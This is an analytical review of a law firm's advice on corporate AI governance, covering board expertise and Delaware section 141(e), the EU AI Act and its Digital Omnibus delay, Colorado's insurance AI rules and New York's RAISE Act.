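In 2022 Debevoise advised boards that lacked AI expertise to consider either training some of their directors or adding new ones with AI experience. The 2023 article mentioned only training. A July 2024 memorandum, *AI: Are Boards Paying Attention?* (Gesser, Regner and colleagues), offered both options again. The memorandum cited a study by the shareholder adviser ISS, which found that fewer than 13 percent of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise, based on filings from September 2022 to September 2023.

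The firm's fullest treatment is an April 2026 memorandum, *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and colleagues), which expresses more doubt about appointing AI experts as directors. It says that few people have both deep AI knowledge and the other qualities a public company director needs, and that very few companies depend on AI enough to need such a director. It also warns that other directors may defer to the expert and stop learning about AI, and that experts from the technology industry may own shares in AI companies or have ties to vendors. Still, it says these difficulties "should not dissuade" a company that finds a suitable candidate, and that every director should have basic AI literacy.

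The worry about deference is reasonable, but a board with no expert is likely to defer to the chief technology officer, who may be defending his or her own project. A conflict of interest is easier to manage in a director who discloses it and stays out of the relevant vote.

The memorandum points to section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law as an alternative to having an expert on the board. Under this provision, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The directors must reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's competence. So a board can rely on its technology chief for reports on AI and bring in legal, consulting and technical advisers for the rest.

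The firm correctly calls section 141(e) a defence "in duty of care cases". But the 2026 memorandum never mentions Caremark claims, the danger the firm's earlier texts stressed. Those claims concern loyalty and bad faith, and section 141(e) adds little protection against them. Directors who honestly rely on a competent report are probably not acting in bad faith anyway, and the section doesn't protect directors who know the report is wrong. It also doesn't help a board that never asked for reports, because that board has nothing to rely on.

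Section 141(e) may matter less than it seems to, even in cases about the duty of care. The State of Delaware explains on its corporate law site that a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for breaches of that duty, though not for breaches of the duty of loyalty. Directors with that protection have less need of section 141(e) to avoid damages.

The larger, practical problem is that directors who know little about AI will find it difficult to judge whether an adviser is competent or an answer makes sense. A technology chief might tell the insurer's board that the claims tool is 98 percent accurate. A director who understood such systems would ask how accurate it is on rejected claims alone, because a tool that pays most claims correctly could still get many of its rejections wrong.

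Boeing's 2021 settlement with shareholders over two fatal crashes took a different approach to expertise by requiring at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) mentions this requirement but does not connect it with the debate about AI experts. Three such directors reduce the risk that everyone defers to one person. But the requirement did not prevent the door plug accident, and few companies depend on AI as completely as Boeing depends on safe aircraft.

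Other firms are more favourable to recruitment. Latham & Watkins reported in *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) that boards were strengthening their AI expertise through "targeted recruitment" as well as training, and that nominating committees were planning for it. Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate* suggests a middle option of appointing non-voting advisory directors for 24 months at a time. It also warns that adding AI to an overloaded audit committee could increase Caremark exposure, which is a reason to be cautious about copying the cybersecurity model.

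An advisory director with experience of automated decisions looks like a sensible start for the insurer, and a permanent seat would be justified if the tool came to decide most claims. Debevoise's memorandum recommends using legal advisers to educate the board and assess AI risks, which is work that law firms like Debevoise sell. A lawyer is the right person to explain the regulator's letter about burst pipes, but the board also needs someone who can tell whether the engineers tested the tool on burst-pipe claims.

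## Advice on the EU AI Act and US rules

The firm's posts on new laws are easier to check than its advice on controls or boards, because anyone can compare them with the text of the law and with what legislators did next. Its commentary on the EU AI Act and on Colorado's rules for insurers goes back to 2023, so some of it is out of date.

### The EU AI Act in February 2025

The EU AI Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few uses, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems (those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit), and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain other AI systems. The duties fall mainly on providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their work. An American company can be either, because the Act also applies when someone uses a system's output in the EU.

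The first duties under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025. *The EU AI Act Countdown Is Over*, published that month by Gesser, Kelly and colleagues, explains them and lists seven bans. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, exploit their vulnerabilities, infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data, infer employees' emotions from biometric data, score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, or scrape the internet and CCTV for facial recognition databases. In the post's words, the seventh ban covers "risk assessment and prediction based solely on profiling or personality traits", unless the output supports a human assessment.

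That last item leaves out the main condition. Article 5 of the Act bans such predictions only when they concern whether a person will commit a criminal offence. The omission matters to the firm's readers. A bank that uses a customer's profile to estimate whether she will repay a loan seems to break the law as the post describes it, but the Act allows credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Other items in the post are also worded more loosely than the Act. Article 5 bans manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It bans emotion recognition in schools as well as workplaces. Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* mentions schools, but the post does not. An eighth ban restricts live biometric identification by police in public places, and the post says only that special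 rules apply to law enforcement. The blog's writers have most reason to be careful with the wording of a rule, and they were not careful enough here, though a bank's lawyer would presumably read the Act before cancelling a project.

They did better on doubtful cases, naming three uses that they expected to receive "significant scrutiny":

- Inserting barely perceptible images or sounds into audio or video to influence what people buy. Much depends on harm, since a nudge towards a different shampoo is unlikely to meet the Act's threshold and a nudge towards gambling might.
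- Analysing job candidates' faces or body language to infer trustworthiness or leadership. These are traits rather than emotions, so a vendor could argue that the ban on reading emotions does not apply.
- Judging customer service agents by their tone of voice when they handle complaints. This comes closest to a plain breach, because software that decides an employee sounds angry is inferring an emotion from his or her voice.

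Fines for using a banned system can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. National authorities could not impose these fines before August 2025.

The other duty in force was AI literacy. Providers and deployers had to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Gesser and colleagues thought this was more about recognising risks than using AI well. They expected people who build, oversee or only use AI systems to need different training.

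The post ends with unusually relaxed advice for a law firm. Companies needed to take only a few steps immediately, mainly checking for banned uses and training staff. Beyond that, the lawyers told them to put much of their effort into the risks of their "high-value applications of AI" rather than into rules that were years from enforcement and might change.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

When the post appeared, most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. By then, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), implementation was visibly off track. The amendment was in force by the end of July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated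 products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. It adds that systems in the first group already on the market by 2 December 2027 will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

The February 2025 advice about timing was good. A company that rushed to finish by August 2026 would have been 16 months early and might have had to redo the work once the standards arrived. The advice also went against the lawyers' short-term interest, since they could have sold companies help with preparing for the high-risk rules.

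The phrase "high-value" is the weak point, because an application's value to a company is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Suppose a supermarket has a sales forecasting tool that saves it millions and a résumé screener that saves it a few hours a week. A manager who took the advice literally would start with the forecasting tool, when they should start with the screener, because it determines who gets an interview.

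The EU postponed only part of the Act. The original bans stayed in force, as did the duties on providers of general-purpose models that began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are interacting with AI, and providers of new systems have had to put machine-readable marks in generated content. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent also took effect that day. Gesser and colleagues gave the correct August 2026 date for the transparency duties, but a reader who remembered only their closing advice could easily have missed it.

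The AI literacy duty was weakened but not removed. According to Gibson Dunn, companies must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to guarantee a particular level. A company that followed Debevoise's advice on training did slightly more than the law now requires, at little cost.

Gesser, Maddox and Hirst (2026) published *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreed* two days after EU negotiators reached their deal. Its subtitle, "More Time, Limited Substantive Change", is a fair summary for banks and insurers. It is less accurate for machinery makers, because the deal largely exempts AI in their products from the Act.

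### Colorado's insurance rules

The firm was much more excited about a short set of draft rules from Colorado. The state's Division of Insurance published them on 1 February 2023 to carry out a 2021 statute that protects insurance customers from unfair discrimination by algorithms and outside data. The draft covered life insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits or home ownership. "Here is where the AI governance laws really start," Gesser wrote to a reporter, according to VentureBeat's *Why Colorado Draft AI Insurance Rules Are a Major Leap Forward*.

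Dinallo, Gesser and colleagues explained why the draft rules caused excitement in *Colorado Draft AI Insurance Rules Are a Watershed for AI Governance Regulation*. The draft set out over two dozen specific requirements in just over four pages, while federal guidance on AI risk took about 65 pages to cover similar ideas. An insurer would need written principles, a cross-departmental committee, an inventory of models, an incident plan and regular reports to the state. The lawyers compared the draft with New York's cybersecurity rules, which had turned a vague duty of "reasonable" security into concrete tasks that other regulators later copied.

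Some people in the industry found the draft too prescriptive, and the lawyers urged insurers to tell the division where broader principles would work better. The lawyers also asked how an insurer could check for discrimination based on religion or sexual orientation when it does not collect that information.

The revised draft of May 2023 largely addressed both points. In *The Revised Colorado AI Insurance Regulations*, Dinallo, Gesser and colleagues reported that the division had narrowed the required checks to race, probably because insurers can at least estimate race from other data. The division had also removed many "onerous" records and dropped the requirements for an incident plan, security controls, and outside auditors where internal resources fell short. In return, it required board oversight, a method for ranking risks, and an annual report signed by an officer. The post's subtitle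 refers to what "Still May Need Fixing", but the lawyers proposed no specific changes.

The firm recommends several of the deleted items to its own clients, such as recording a model's inputs and training data and planning for incidents. It can consistently think a practice wise and oppose making it compulsory for every model, but a voluntary practice protects customers only at the companies that choose it. The new framework also narrowed the checks to race, so insurers no longer had to look for unfair discrimination by sex, disability or religion, though the 2021 statute still forbids it.

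The final version, issued on 21 September 2023, added a requirement that insurers remedy any unfair discrimination they detect. Under the statute, discrimination is unfair only if the outside data correlates with a protected trait, its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and the outcome exceeds what the data's link to real insurance costs can reasonably explain. An insurer may therefore charge more based on something that predicts early death, but only by as much as the prediction justifies.

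Debevoise's *The Final Colorado AI Insurance Regulations* (2023) accepts that a duty to fix discrimination "may seem unobjectionable". The firm worried about a second draft rule, published a week later, on how life insurers must test for discrimination. Insurers would have to estimate every applicant's race using a statistical method based on first names, surnames and addresses. The method produces many errors, so the firm feared that insurers would have to correct "noise discrimination" found only in the data, and would treat some customers unfairly as a result.

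For example, suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for insurance, and half of each group live in poor neighbourhoods. The insurer accepts 80 percent of applicants from poor neighbourhoods and 90 percent of the others, so it accepts 85 percent of each race. Now suppose the method misclassifies 100 white applicants from poor neighbourhoods as Black, and 100 Black applicants from richer ones as white. The measured rates become 84 percent for Black applicants and 86 percent for white applicants, although the true rates are equal. Closing this measured gap would create a real difference in acceptance rates.

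But errors can also hide discrimination, and the firm warned only about the kind that costs insurers money. If the insurer accepted 90 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants, and the method misclassified a random fifth of each group, the measured rates would be 88 and 82 percent, a gap of six points instead of ten.

Its fear had not come true two years later. Debevoise's memorandum *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) reported that the division had published no update on the testing rule since September 2023. The division had extended the governance rules to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. Those insurers had to send a progress report by 1 December 2025 and annual reports from July 2026. Data from a car about its speed and location now counts as external data. The amended rules require insurers to remedy discrimination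 found through the division's tests, which makes the lack of those tests more awkward. The division also dropped a proposal that insurers give customers a clear explanation of how the data led to an adverse decision.

Debevoise was partly right to predict that other regulators would follow Colorado. The state's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, told InsuranceNewsNet that much of what other states were doing "really does align very well" with Colorado's approach to governance. Conway is not a neutral judge, though, and he did not say the same about testing. The firm often makes such forecasts. Posts collected by NYU Compliance & Enforcement suggest that the EU AI Act might spread as Europe's data protection law had, and that a New York proposal on insurers' use of AI might spread as the state's cybersecurity rules had. Each forecast was reasonable, but together they give clients reason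 to prepare for nearly every new AI rule.

### Other state rules and the federal gap

Besides its insurance rules, Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 covering important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education, but it never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the duties to run a risk programme, assess a system's impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when they are interacting with AI, notify them within 30 days of an adverse decision, correct wrong data on request, and offer a meaningful human review. Companies that had already written impact assessments for the 2024 law had prepared for a duty that never took effect, which further supports Debevoise's advice about distant rules.

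The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could delay it. LawFuel reported that a court had paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to Mondaq, insurers already covered by the 2021 statute are exempt from the new law, so they need to keep following the insurance rules instead.

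California's privacy agency finalised its own rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and the duties they impose also start on 1 January 2027. Gesser, Skrzypczyk and colleagues reported the vote in *CPPA Adopts Long Awaited Rulemaking Package*, after writing about the drafts three times. DLA Piper (2026) explains that Californians can opt out of automated decisions unless the company offers an appeal to a human reviewer, while Coloradans get the human review but cannot opt out. A company operating in both states could use one process by offering everyone a human review.

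President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explains that the order relies on federal agencies and funding conditions, and does not itself override state law. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected the order to have limited practical effect in the short and medium term. In its overview for Chambers' *USA* rankings, Debevoise calls American AI regulation "patchy, evolving, and uncertain".

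As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes proposals ranging from making laboratories evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, to pausing work on self-improving AI. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, points out that a pause would need an enforceable definition of self-improvement.

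### How the firm would regulate AI

The blog's lawyers have also argued about what the rules should be. In *Regulators Should Treat AI Like Employees to Avoid Stifling Innovation* (2022), Gesser, Patterson and colleagues criticise "rights-based" rules, which impose the same duties on every system that meets a definition. A large company may run thousands of models, from spam filters to lending tools, and carefully reviewing all of them would take effort away from the few dangerous ones. Companies check most employees lightly, supervise them afterwards, and save long vetting for sensitive jobs such as chief financial officer. The lawyers want regulators to let companies treat AI the same way. They add that heavy rules favour the largest companies, which can best afford them, and that human decisions can also be biased and opaque.

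The case against wasting effort on spam filters is convincing, but the comparison with employees fails because of scale. A biased recruiter affects only the candidates he or she sees, and a colleague may judge others differently. A biased screening model can reject the same kind of person every time, and if many employers buy the same model, that person may have few other places to apply. Light vetting makes sense for a junior employee partly because one such employee can do only limited harm.

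One of the post's examples also weakens its argument. The lawyers call New York City's law on AI in hiring "largely rights based", yet hiring comes first in their list of high-risk uses. The law covers only hiring, so it already focuses on a high-risk use, and their real objection seems to be to uniform duties within that field.

A 2023 post proposes a system of regulation. MacGregor, Gesser and colleagues wrote it with SIFMA, the trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers. They disclose that Debevoise helped SIFMA prepare a response to a federal agency and that the post grew out of that response, so it is best read as advocacy for the industry. Under the proposal, each company would run much the same inventory, risk rating and internal review that Debevoise recommends to clients, and the company's existing industry regulators would supervise the process.

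A bank could adopt SIFMA's plan without much disruption, but it would make nearly every important decision itself, including which systems to cover, how risky each one is and how much risk is too much. It could also decide how and when audits happen "and who can conduct those audits". The audits would concentrate on the risk programme, not on individual AI systems, so a lender with well-kept records could pass even if its model wrongly rejected thousands of borrowers. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford analysis of registration, licensing and auditing, describes audits as effective but expensive and stresses the auditor's independence. SIFMA's plan would cost less largely because it gives up that independence.

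Relying on existing regulators is easier to defend, because bank examiners understand banks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) disagree in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They compare using laws written for other industries and purposes to the shortcuts programmers take under deadline, which make every later change harder, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Their argument is strongest for the companies that build general-purpose models, because they have no traditional supervisor, and weaker for a bank's credit model, which already has one.

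### New York's RAISE Act

New York has given part of that job to an existing regulator. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, developers of frontier models will then have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act does not cover most of the blog's readers, such as an insurer that uses a frontier model to draft letters, because they are not developers.

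Debevoise's lawyers often treat a new rule as a signal to companies it doesn't cover. In all three Colorado posts of 2023, they suggested that such companies consider measuring their own programmes against the rules in case other regulators adopted something similar. The RAISE Act is relevant to companies outside its scope because of who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that enforcement will fall to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises many of the banks and insurers Debevoise advises. Officials who read developers' incident reports will learn how frontier models fail, and they may start asking banks and insurers whether they have planned for the same failures.

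The duties do not transfer well, because an insurer cannot explain how another company trained or tested a model. But the insurer can read the developer's published risk documents before signing a contract, and require its vendor to tell it about any incident that affects the model it uses.
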